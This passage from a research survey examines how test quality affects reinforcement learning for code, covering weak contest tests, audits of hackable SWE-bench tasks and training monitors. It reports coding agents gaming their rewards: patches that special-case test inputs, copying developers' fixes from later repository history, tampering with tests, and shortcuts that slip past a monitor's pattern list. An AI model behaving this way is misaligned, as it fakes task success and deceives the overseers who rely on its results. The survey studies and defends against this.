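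The reduced suites have about 20 tests per problem, a fifth of the full number, and those from DeepSeek-R1 still rejected 94.7% of the wrong programs in the evaluation. That figure may be too high, because Themis chooses the tests using wrong programs made in the same way.

### High rewards on KodCode, low accuracy on LiveCodeBench

Ye and colleagues then trained Qwen models of 7 billion parameters on TACO and on KodCode, a set in which models wrote the problems, the solutions and the tests. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The last column averages LiveCodeBench and the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP:

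| Training problems | Tests | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 15.9% | 57.2% |
| KodCode, 10,000 at random | original | 16.4% | 56.7% |
| KodCode, 10,000 after filtering | original | 17.5% | 57.7% |
| KodCode, 10,000 after filtering | Themis | 19.4% | 58.8% |
| TACO | original | 18.7% | 57.9% |
| TACO | Themis | 20.1% | 59.4% |

During training on the random KodCode problems, the average reward quickly rose towards 1, the maximum, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose by only half a point overall. Ye and colleagues attribute this to wrong programs passing the tests. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every program passes.

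A reward near 1 could also mean that the problems were easy and the programs correct. The model would again learn little, so LiveCodeBench accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases. The filtered problems help because Ye and colleagues had removed easy problems and those with too few tests. (Their text puts the result below the untrained model's, but their table shows it half a point above.) Replacing the tests on the filtered problems raised LiveCodeBench accuracy by another 1.9 points, which suggests that the original tests had missed mistakes.

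The comparison between KodCode and TACO is less informative because the two sets contain different problems. On TACO, the Themis tests raised the average for all four models by 0.8 to 1.8 points. (One printed average, 56.7, should be 53.9, judging by the other figures in its row.) The gains on LiveCodeBench were between 0.6 and 1.4 points. This comparison may not have used exactly the same problems either, because Ye and colleagues left out those for which Themis failed to produce tests.

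They present the TACO result as a case of model-written tests matching or beating tests by human experts. But He and colleagues and *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) both list TACO among the datasets for which a language model wrote test inputs directly. The improvement may therefore come from better checks and more tests per problem rather than from any advantage of models over human experts.

### Tests aimed at nearly correct programs

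Adding more tests of the same kind soon stops helping, as the TCGBench results suggest. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* presents RobustTests, a method that starts from faulty programs and looks for inputs that expose them:

1. A model, Kimi K2, writes faulty programs for a problem. The method keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all, and only one program for each pattern of passes and failures.
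2. The model reads these programs and the reference solution, and writes tests that the reference should pass and at least one faulty program should fail.
3. A validator removes inputs that break the rules, the reference solution recalculates the outputs, and the method drops any test that catches none of the faulty programs.
4. The method groups the remaining tests by which faulty programs they catch, then picks tests from each group in turn.

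For one problem, the process started with 177 existing tests and 12 faulty programs. The model wrote 75 new tests, the checks removed four, and the final suite contained 40 of the remaining 248.

The researchers estimate that the validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests, and that about 10% of those it accepted were still invalid. The same example shows how an invalid test can be accepted. The problem gives the shape of a tree and, for each node, the sum of its distances to all the others. The program has to find the length of every edge, and the rules guarantee that whole-number lengths exist. The validator checks that the edges form a tree and that the numbers are in range, but not that whole-number lengths fit the sums. One accepted test has eight nodes in a line, and its first edge would have to be 2/3 long. The reference solution returns 0 for this edge, so a correct program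 that rounds differently fails the test. Another test, which the paper uses to illustrate its checks, has the same flaw, since its first edge would have to be 3/4 long.

The method allows for such tests by giving partial rewards. In the printed formula, a program earns the highest reward when the number of tests it passes is 1. The surrounding text describes a reward based on pass rates, so the formula must mean that the share is 1:

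- reward = 1.1 if the program passes every test
- reward = −0.1 if it passes none
- reward = 0.1 × (tests passed ÷ all tests) otherwise

With 40 tests, a program that fails one gets a reward of 0.0975, and a program that fails 20 gets 0.05. Suppose one bad test rejects all the correct programs in a group, and no other program passes all the tests. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the model would learn nothing from that group. With partial rewards, the correct programs still get higher rewards than those that fail many tests, and GRPO enlarges the small differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. But a wrong program that fails one good test gets the same 0.0975 as a correct program that fails one bad test.

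The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems from CodeContests+, an expanded version of CodeContests, with about 40 tests per problem. These are the LiveCodeBench scores:

| Tests | All-or-nothing reward | Partial reward |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02 | 67.21 |

The paper's headline gain of 3 points combines new tests with a new reward, and the tests alone account for 2.4 points. Most of the benefit from the tests disappeared without the validator, so tests aimed at faulty programs were of little use when too many of the tests broke the rules. Partial rewards also helped most without the validator, as expected if they compensate for bad tests.

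### New tests that reject correct programs

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of error before and after adding tests. They mainly wanted to train models to write faster programs, but first they needed tests that rejected incorrect ones. They started with CodeContests and its human submissions. CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, wrote programs to generate inputs, and the researchers used human solutions to get the expected outputs. They kept a set of 15 inputs only if at least two human solutions gave the same outputs for all 15.

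In a random sample of 300 problems, 257 received new tests. On those problems, the average share of wrong submissions that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. But the share of submissions labelled correct that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. This second share did not change on 121 problems, but it fell by more than 50 percentage points on 20.

The researchers examined individual problems from a smaller sample to find out why:

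| What the new tests did | Wrong programs that pass | "Correct" programs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Caught 26 wrong programs and three faulty "correct" ones | 32.91% → 0% | 100% → 98.28% |
| Found real bugs only in "correct" programs | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.67% |
| Used inputs too large for most correct programs | 5.26% → 0% | 100% → 11.76% |
| Broke the rules for inputs | 27.59% → 0% | 100% → 48.00% |

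The first two suites improved the labels as well as the tests. The last two look just as good when judged only on wrong programs, since every wrong program failed. In the fee example, a test might break a rule by using an age of −3. The original function returns 10, so a correct program that raises an error for a negative age would fail the test.

Chambon and colleagues therefore removed the new tests on which more than 20% of the correct programs ran out of time, or more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong answer. They limited how many tests these rules could remove from each problem. If more than 25% of the correct programs still failed, or more than 5% of the wrong ones still passed, they dropped the problem. This stage reduced the collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061. They avoided stricter filtering partly because it might leave mostly easy problems, whose original tests were already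 good enough.

Training with the enlarged suites gave mixed results. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with them solved 46.9% of the researchers' own test problems, compared with 43.5% when trained with the original tests. This is a much larger difference than Zhang found, and the model also saw each training problem about 30 times instead of three. But the evaluation included new tests from the same generators, which may have favoured the model trained with the enlarged suites. On LiveCodeBench, the Qwen model scored 42.1% with the enlarged suites and 44.2% with the original tests. CWM also scored lower with the enlarged suites, at 55.2% instead of 56.4%. The tests in LiveCodeBench are small and fast, so handling large inputs well may not raise a model's score.

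### Trading one error for the other

When a program has to pass every test, adding a test can only turn passes into failures, so it can lower the false-positive rate and raise the false-negative rate. As tests are added, detection of wrong programs levels off, but each new test is another chance to reject correct ones. Choosing 40 tests from 200 can therefore make a suite more accurate and reduce the compute needed to run it.

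The measure J, which subtracts both error rates from 1, roughly measures the balance between them. Using the averages from Chambon and colleagues' 257 problems, J falls from 0.92 to 0.88 when the new tests are added without filtering. By this measure, the stricter suites were slightly worse overall, even though they caught three quarters of the wrong programs that had previously passed. But J understates the new tests' accuracy here, because it counts every rejected "correct" program as a false negative, and some of those programs had real bugs. If about 40% of these newly rejected programs were wrong, J would be at least as high as before.

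Replacing existing tests, instead of only adding to them, can reduce both the number of incorrect programs accepted and the number of correct programs rejected. He et al. compared their tests with existing ones on programs written by a Qwen model. With their tests, the share of accepted programs that were correct and the share of correct programs that were accepted each rose by about 11 percentage points on average.

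Checking tests against one reference solution isn't enough to ensure that they are valid. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) calls for suites that the reference solution passes and that plausible wrong programs fail. But if the reference solution also supplies the expected outputs, it will always pass them. The reference solutions in the RobustTests audit ran without failures, even though about a tenth of the accepted tests were invalid. Several independent human solutions are a better check, because they may disagree on an input that breaks the problem's rules. The rejected submissions in Chambon and colleagues' sample show that agreement between two such solutions can still be too weak a check.

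Only some of the training experiments isolate the effect of the tests. The table gives changes in percentage points on LiveCodeBench, except for AceReason-Nemotron, whose paper refers only to an evaluation set:

| Comparison | What changes | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AceReason-Nemotron, weak tests added | problems and tests | sudden drop |
| AceReason-Nemotron, wrong tests added | problems and tests | early plateau |
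| Random KodCode problems or TACO, original tests | problems and tests | 2.3 higher with TACO |
| Filtered KodCode, Themis tests | tests | +1.9 |
| TACO, Themis tests, four models | tests, and perhaps a few problems | +0.6 to +1.4 |
| CodeContests+, RobustTests | tests | +2.4 |
| CodeContests+, RobustTests with partial rewards | tests and reward | +3.0 |
| CodeContests, enlarged suites, two models | tests | −1.2 and −2.1 |

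When mainly the tests changed, the effects were modest and not always positive, and no comparison showed a collapse like the one at NVIDIA. The Themis and RobustTests results don't include repeated runs, so a difference of about one point could be chance. The most consistent evidence for better tests is that Themis improved LiveCodeBench accuracy for all four models on TACO and again on KodCode.

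## Wrong fixes that pass in repository repair: an audit and two remedies

A contest problem specifies inputs and outputs precisely, but a bug report in a real project may only describe a symptom. The tests used to judge whether a coding agent has repaired the bug usually come from the developer who fixed it first. An audit from November 2026 found that many patches that pass such tests behave differently from the developer's fix, and some are wrong. In one experiment, strengthening the tests led to better results after training. Stronger tests don't help when an agent passes by copying the original fix, so another team also monitored how its agent worked.

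### How repository tasks grade a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built a benchmark from the history of 12 popular Python projects:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files.
2. They ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing.
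3. A model receives the issue and the old code, and writes a patch. It succeeds if the patch makes the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that passed before.

This left 2,294 tasks. The median task has 51 tests that check that existing behaviour still works. However, in 60% of the tasks only one test fails before the fix, so that test alone checks whether the bug is gone. *Arctic-SWE* points out that the person who writes this test already has the fix, and usually wants to stop the bug from coming back rather than to reject every wrong repair.

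SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. According to *SERA* (2026), human annotators checked that each task is solvable and that its tests judge solutions correctly. The annotators missed many faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

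Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built R2E-Gym, a set of over 8,100 training tasks, from individual code changes, many of which had no bug report. They used the developers' tests where a change came with some, and generated tests where it didn't. A language model, given the failing tests, wrote the task descriptions.

### Searching for patches that pass but behave differently

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for patches that pass without solving the issue. The main audit covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 22 from the astronomy library Astropy and 27 from Django, all with developer-written tests. It has four steps:

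1. A language model reads the issue, the failing tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It then writes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the issue.
2. The benchmark's own grading software runs the patches.
3. Rajan discards any passing patch whose changed lines match the reference patch.
4. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan runs it on the reference patch and on each remaining patch, and counts the task as "hackable" if any patch gives a different result.

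Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote 127 patches, of which 25 passed, on 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was the reference fix, apart from trivial differences in wording. This left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks in three runs, averaging 57.8%. The test suites were the same, so each rate depends on the model doing the searching as well as on the tests.

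A hackable task doesn't necessarily accept a wrong patch. If the reference patch for the fee function changes `age > 65` to `age >= 65`, another patch might make the same change and also raise an error for negative ages. That patch behaves differently from the reference, but it isn't wrong if the issue never mentions negative ages. Counting only differences on inputs stated in the issue lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Rajan also read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found that eight tasks (16.3%) accepted a patch that was clearly a hack, often one that handled only the names or values in the tests. Nobody has read the 179 differing patches by Sonnet 5.5.

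The searching model's prompt also included an excerpt of the reference patch, which an agent in training wouldn't have. When Rajan removed the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were now the reference fix, although the prompt asked for patches that don't solve the issue. Counting every pass as a hack would therefore have misclassified almost a third of them. The model may have remembered the reference fixes from its training data, or the shortest passing patch may be the correct one when a bug is small.

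Hackable tasks could inflate benchmark scores, but the evidence is modest. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, models solved the 28 hackable tasks from Sonnet 5.5's first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because a task can only be hackable if the searching model can pass it, and such tasks are easier for other models too. When Rajan combined the three runs and compared hackable tasks with others the searching model could pass, a small difference remained that was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014).

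Newer benchmarks have the same problem to varying degrees. SWE-bench Pro V2's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 original tasks, but Sonnet 5.5 still found hacks for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. On DeepSWE, another repository benchmark, it found hacks for 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan used a stricter rule for DeepSWE, counting a patch only if it failed a new test that the reference patch passes.

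Models submit far fewer wrong patches when nobody asks them to cheat. Among 1,344 passing patches by DeepSWE's top five models, Rajan's reviews confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits used different models and attempts, and Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so 0.9% is a minimum and the true rate is uncertain.

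### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan also checked patches that had already served as training data. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks made by putting bugs into real projects so that some of the existing tests fail. Its developers fine-tuned an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on 5,016 trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did on a task. They kept only trajectories whose final patch passed the tests, so the tests determined what the model learned from, much as they do in reinforcement learning.

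Rajan extracted 3,973 of the patches and found that 280 matched the reference fix. From the others, Rajan took one patch per task in 12 projects and compared its behaviour with the reference. This gave a result for 873 patches:

| Finding | Patches | How Rajan established it |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 (60.7%) | by running both patches |
| Differs on a case the issue describes | 169 (19.4%) | by running both patches on inputs that a model chose and labelled |
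| Is a wrong fix | 60 (6.9%) | by having Claude Opus 5.5 review the 169 differences |

The 19.4% includes many harmless differences, for example in the order or formatting of results. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 91 of the 169 patches harmless and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

The 6.9% figure depends on which model reviews the patches. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same 169 patches without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and called another 32 wrong. The share of the 873 patches judged wrong is therefore 6.4% if both models must reject a patch and 10.5% if one rejection is enough. No person labelled any of the cases, and the two models come from the same developer, so they may share some mistakes.

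The wrong fixes all passed the tests. Some checked for the specific inputs used in the tests, which is reward hacking. Others may have been ordinary mistakes or omissions. One removed security checks from a login service, and another loaded only 400 of a library's 589 lexers, which split text into meaningful pieces.

Two other sets of training data had lower rates. Of 485 patches from the data used to train another agent on R2E-Gym tasks, 16.7% differed from the reference on a case in the issue, and the first review judged 5.4% to be wrong fixes. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, from October 2026, Rajan found nine wrong fixes among 384 patches, or 2.3%, but a stricter review produced this figure, which may explain part of the difference. In two of the nine cases, the original developer had combined the fix with unrelated work and the tests checked only the unrelated part, so a patch that ignored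 the issue could earn the full reward.

### Tests written to repair a suite

An obvious remedy is to add a test that rejects the wrong patch. For 11 of the audited tasks, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests and ran each one on the reference patch. Of the 111 tests, 40 passed, 65 failed, and six gave no result. The 65 that failed were 61.9% of the tests with a result, and adding them to the suite would have made it reject correct patches.

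Rajan examined six tests that failed in this way and found a bug in each. One imported a class in a way that didn't match the project's code, and another passed the same argument twice. A third expected Django's `escape()` to decode HTML characters, but it encodes them. So the model made mistakes in the surrounding code as well as in the expected results.

The procedure may have raised the failure rate. Whenever a test failed on the reference patch, the model tried again, so the tasks it found hardest could contribute more tests. The 11 tasks also included the three whose only passing patches were copies of the reference fix, and a test that rejects such a copy must reject the reference too. Sonnet 4 is an old model, and a current one might do better.

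Still, Jain and colleagues found similar problems when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write tests that help choose between an agent's candidate patches. For most SWE-bench Verified problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the highest-ranked correct patch from the highest-ranked wrong one. Many tests failed even on the correct patch, mainly because the tests had bugs. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests were fault-enforcing and could push a wrong patch above a correct one.

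Passing on the reference patch isn't enough, because a useful test must also fail on the wrong patch. At first, Rajan had a model judge this by reading the test. Across four versions of the repair process, the judge approved 92 tests. Running the tests settled 61 of these cases:

| Result of running a test that the judge approved | Tests |
|---|---|
| Passes on the reference and fails on the wrong patch | 31 |
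| Fails on the reference | 14 |
| Passes on both | 16 |

The judge was therefore wrong about half the time. Filtering out tests that fail on the reference removed one kind of error, but 16 of the remaining 42 verdicts were wrong. Without this filter, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

A reliable check runs each new test on both patches and keeps it only if it is fault-revealing, meaning it passes on the reference patch and fails on the wrong one. Rajan applied this check to tests for 324 wrong fixes from the SWE-smith data, the 60 above and 264 from a second search. The process produced a verified test for 290 of them, or about 90%. For the other 34, no test met both conditions. The process also produced a verified test for each of the nine wrong fixes from Open-SWE-Traces.

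This success rate is consistent with the 61.9% failure rate because the first counts wrong fixes and the second counts individual tests, and many bad tests can precede a good one. For each of the 324 patches, Rajan had already found an input on which it differed from the reference, so a suitable test was likely to exist.

Even a verified test may miss other wrong patches. It may also reject correct patches that work differently from the reference, and the many harmless differences in the training data suggest this risk is real.

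### Arctic-SWE: training on the same tasks with stronger tests

Rajan didn't train any models. In *Arctic-SWE* (October 2026), researchers from the data company Snowflake and three universities tested whether training with stronger test suites produces a better agent. They started with 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym and two other collections, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. In every task, the tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch.

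An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B then audited each suite by writing two kinds of patch and scoring them exactly as in training:

- **Plausible but wrong patches**, based on the issue alone. A good suite should reject them.
- **Correct patches that differ from the reference.** A good suite should accept them.

The audit classified 5,351 suites (30.0%) as too loose and 3,143 (17.6%) as too restrictive. Running the patches showed whether they passed, but the agent decided which ones were correct. One loose suite, from the image library Pillow, tested a function that was supposed to invert a black-and-white image. Like Suite A, its test called the function without checking what it returned, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned the full reward.

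It is unclear who wrote most of the loose tests. Scale-SWE supplied 3,210 of the 5,351 suites. *Arctic-SWE* calls its tests human-written in one appendix, but in another describes an agent that creates them.

The researchers strengthened the loose suites in three steps:

1. The same Qwen model reads the issue, the reference patch and the tests, and decides whether a partial fix or shortcut could pass. It left 281 suites unchanged because it considered them strong enough.
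2. For the others, it adds tests or tightens existing assertions. Every new check has to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. The model may not simply require details of the reference patch.
3. The researchers accept the new suite only if it still fails on the old code and passes on the reference patch.

They accepted 4,909 of the 5,351 suites, or 91.7%. Some changes were small. For example, one original test contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which accepts any list that isn't empty because Python treats the 1 as an error message, not as the required length it was apparently meant to be. The strengthened test compares the list with its exact expected contents.

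The final step is less demanding than Rajan's check, because the new suite doesn't have to reject a wrong patch that the old suite accepted. The researchers added this requirement later and applied it to 20 tasks, but not to the suites they had used for training. In 114 of the strengthened suites, grading never included the added tests. The researchers don't report how often the new suites reject correct patches that differ from the reference.

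For the main comparison, they trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in two arms. Both arms used the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and the other with the strengthened ones. The researchers then measured how many of 483 SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved, averaging over four attempts:

| | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score | at most 55.5% up to step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |
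| Training tasks mastered by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

The strengthened arm was ahead at every comparison. Its lead at step 200 was at least 3.6 points, much larger than the 0.2-point lead in the MBPP experiment, perhaps because the audit had flagged every suite in this comparison as loose.

A task counts as mastered when all eight attempts in a group pass, and it then leaves the training set. More tasks left early under the original tests, presumably including some the model had solved incorrectly. This may have contributed to the difference in scores, since the arm with strengthened tests kept training on more tasks. In a separate run, the 4B model's average reward on mastered tasks fell from about 0.95 to 0.85 within 150 steps, so removing tasks early can itself be harmful. The comparison also seems to rest on one run per arm, and some of the passes on SWE-bench Verified may be wrong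 fixes.

The best overall scores in *Arctic-SWE* come from other runs, in which only the 9-billion-parameter model was trained with strengthened tests. "Audited tasks" in the table are the 7,500 that passed the audit, including 1,233 whose issue text the agent had rewritten to mention everything the tests require. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark of the same kind.

| Model | Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Pro, version 1 | Pro, version 2 |
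|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | none | 47.4% | 25.0% | 37.9% |
| 4B | R2E-Gym, original tests | 62.0% | 38.3% | 60.5% |
| 4B | audited tasks | 65.0% | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| 9B | none | 56.2% | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| 9B | audited tasks and strengthened suites | 65.7% | 39.6% | 70.2% |

Training on R2E-Gym with its original tests produced most of the 4B model's improvement. The audited tasks added three points on SWE-bench Verified and nothing on SWE-bench Pro. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified to choose the checkpoint and settings, which may inflate the scores on that benchmark.

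For the 9B model, an earlier run without strengthened suites reached 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified. A later run with them scored 1.9 points higher, but it also changed two other training settings, so the strengthened suites may not be the reason for the gain. The paired 4B experiment is the best evidence that the tests matter.

### Removing tasks whose tests don't match the instruction

Developers can drop a task instead of repairing its test suite. *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) describes a judge that filters the Qwen Team's training tasks this way. The judge is an agent that can read the project's files and tests and run commands. It decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instruction requires. For example, some instructions referred to private chat discussions, and some tests required a spelling mistake from the original code.

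The judge was better at assessing instructions than tests. On tasks that people had labelled, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91% to 95% for whether the instructions were clear and 75% to 81% for whether the tests matched the instructions. To assess the match, the judge has to work out what the tests check, which can be hard to see from the code. It did best when it could also read the reference patch.

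Training an internal Qwen model on the filtered tasks improved its results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but left those on SWE-bench Verified about the same. The team shows these results only as curves. The team also found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it often solved. A developer who kept unsolved tasks because they seemed difficult could therefore end up with many that have unclear instructions or the wrong tests.

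*Arctic-SWE* makes a similar comparison. The 4B model did better after training on the 7,500 tasks that passed the audit than on 7,500 others, most of which had failed it. This supports filtering, but the two sets contained different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tests as well as the paired experiment does. Filtering also discards a lot of data, since the audit removed 58% of the tasks that had passed the basic check.

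A judge that has already seen the tests might read their requirements into a vague instruction. To reduce this risk, the agent described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) first lists the requirements that follow from the instruction and the original code, and only then looks at the hidden tests and the reference patch.

### Passing by copying the fix

Better tests can't catch an agent that copies the developer's fix, because any test that rejects the copy also rejects the reference patch. Rewarding the copy trains the model to look for existing fixes, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

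Models can quickly learn during training to look for the fix in the project's later history. In one *Arctic-SWE* run, where a 9B model still had access to this history, the share of attempts that looked into it rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The researchers now delete the later history and block internet access. They also tested Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Pro tasks, making 60 attempts with these precautions and 60 without. The model passed 65% of the attempts without the precautions and 50% with them. It had used a shortcut in 19 of the 39 passes without the precautions, and in none of the passes with them.

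Such habits may have wider effects. Rajan cites research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalised to broader misbehaviour.

Blocking known routes to a solution does not always prevent an agent from obtaining it. The Qwen Team had removed later commits from its training environments and disabled the internet for tasks that didn't need it. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the agent still obtained some form of the solution in 4.3% of attempts, and that 72.3% of these passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. Attempts in which the agent tampered with the tests or fitted its patch to visible ones passed less often than average, so these shortcuts seemed to help little, though the agent may have used them mostly on harder tasks.

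The team therefore added a monitor that works throughout training:

1. It records the agent's commands, internet access, use of the project's history, and the files it opens or edits.
2. It compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns. If it finds a match, a penalty reduces the reward.
3. At intervals, another agent reviews a sample of recent attempts, especially those that passed or triggered the monitor. The team adds any new recurring shortcut to the list.

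The table gives averages over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. The last row is the sum of the other two:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with no suspicious behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passes with suspicious behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor looks almost eight points better when judged by tests alone. During its training, the overall pass rate stayed high while the share of clean passes fell sharply.

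The 20-point rise in clean passes may overstate how many more bugs the monitored model can fix, because the other model might have solved some of the same tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. The same monitor supplied the training penalty and classified passes as clean, so a model that learned a shortcut missing from the list would avoid the penalty, and its passes would count as clean until a reviewer noticed the pattern. Good tests are still necessary alongside the monitor, because an agent can work honestly and still submit a wrong patch that passes a weak suite.

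## Training models to write better tests: UTRL and CURE

Researchers can train a model to write better tests from the start instead of repairing weak suites one at a time. They can use reinforcement learning for this too, but they first have to decide what makes a test worth rewarding.

### What to reward

Coverage is easy to reward because a tool can measure it without knowing any correct outputs. But a coverage reward would score Suite A, which checks almost nothing, as highly as Suite C. Partly for this reason, *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) gave coverage no weight in its reward.

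Another option is to reward a test for passing on the code the model is reading. This discourages wrong expected outputs if the code is correct, but if the code is faulty, the model learns to write tests that enforce the faults.

It is better to reward tests that correct programs pass and wrong programs fail. A mutation tool or a language model can easily produce wrong programs. Knowing which programs are correct is harder and requires a reference solution or some substitute. Without one, many tests would be invalid. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four recent models wrote suites for repository tasks from the specification alone, and a correct human implementation passed only 30% to 56% of them.

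### UTRL: training a test writer against a coder

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, one to write tests and the other to write programs. Their method, UTRL, used 15,249 contest problems from TACO. Each problem needs a reference solution but no existing tests. The test writer trains first:

1. It reads the problem description and writes a set of tests, each with an input and an expected output. It doesn't see any code.
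2. The coder writes eight programs for the same problem.
3. UTRL runs the tests on the reference solution. Tests that pass count as valid.
4. UTRL runs the valid tests on the eight programs and calculates the reward.

- discrimination reward = programs that fail at least one valid test ÷ programs tried
- validity reward = valid tests ÷ (number of tests written, or 12 if that is larger)
- total reward = 0.85 × discrimination reward + 0.15 × validity reward

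(The paper's printed formula for the discrimination reward instead counts programs that pass at least one valid test, but its text and worked example match the version above.)

Suppose the coder makes eight attempts at the fee function. Two are correct, one has the `age > 65` fault, and five give a wrong fee at age 70 or 20. Suite B exposes those five and has two valid tests, for a total reward of 0.56. Suite C also exposes the boundary fault and earns 0.68. Adding "age 65 pays 10" to either suite wouldn't raise its reward, because the test fails on the reference solution. It wouldn't lower the reward either, because an extra invalid test does that only when the suite has more than 12 tests.

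The coder then trains on the same problems, and its reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes. Next, the test writer trains again against the improved coder. On held-out problems, the discrimination reward levelled off at 0.626 in the first round. It fell to 0.375 once the coder had improved, then rose to 0.447 as the test writer trained against it. A third round brought no notable improvement.

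The reference solution keeps invalid tests from affecting the discrimination reward, but the trained model still writes them. Just under 35% of its tests were invalid, compared with more than half when Lee and colleagues removed the validity reward. Without the minimum of 12 in the formula, the model learned to copy two or three examples from the problem statement, which are almost certain to be valid.

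To evaluate the tests, the researchers had other models write 32 programs for each of 945 held-out TACO problems and chose the program that passed the most generated tests. They then checked it against TACO's own tests, which average 202 per problem and may include model-written inputs. The table gives the share of chosen programs that passed all of them:

| Source of the tests used to choose | Programs by Qwen3-8B | Programs by Qwen3-14B |
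|---|---|---|
| none (no selection) | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 11.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, UTRL | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| TACO | 20.3% | 24.2% |

UTRL beat supervised training by about three points, although the supervised model had learned from TACO's own tests. Reasoning may explain part of this lead, because the UTRL model reasons before writing each test, while the supervised examples contained only tests. The researchers also tried supervised examples with reasoning, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the resulting tests were worse for choosing programs. They suspect Gemini's tests were less demanding than TACO's.

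The coder also benefited, solving 15.3% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 15.9% for a coder trained on TACO's tests and under 12% for one trained on tests by GPT-4o. If the GPT-4o tests were not filtered, some of the difference between UTRL and GPT-4o is due to UTRL's check against the reference solution.

GPT-4.1 is no longer a strong comparison. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), five coding agents with no special training came within 1.7 percentage points of official contest suites at catching the logic bugs those suites catch. But the agents had a reference solution while writing their tests, which UTRL's test writer doesn't have.

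### CURE: one model in both roles

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, present CURE, which trains a single model to write both programs and tests. It doesn't need reference solutions, but it does need existing tests that the researchers trust. They used 4,500 problems from CodeContests with the tests in that dataset:

1. The model reads the problem and writes 16 programs and, separately, 16 tests.
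2. CURE runs every program on every generated test and on the dataset's tests, and records the results in a table.
3. A program's reward is the number of dataset tests it passes. If it passes all of them, CURE treats it as correct.
4. If every correct program passes a generated test, the test's reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is negative, and its size is the number of wrong programs that pass.

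The table applies this to three versions of the fee function, assuming that the dataset's tests identify the faulty one:

| Program | Age 20 pays 10 | Age 65 pays 5 | Age 65 pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age >= 65` (correct) | pass | pass | fail |
| `age > 64` (correct) | pass | pass | fail |
| `age > 65` (faulty) | pass | fail | pass |
| **Programs that pass** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **CURE reward** | 0 | +1 | −1 |

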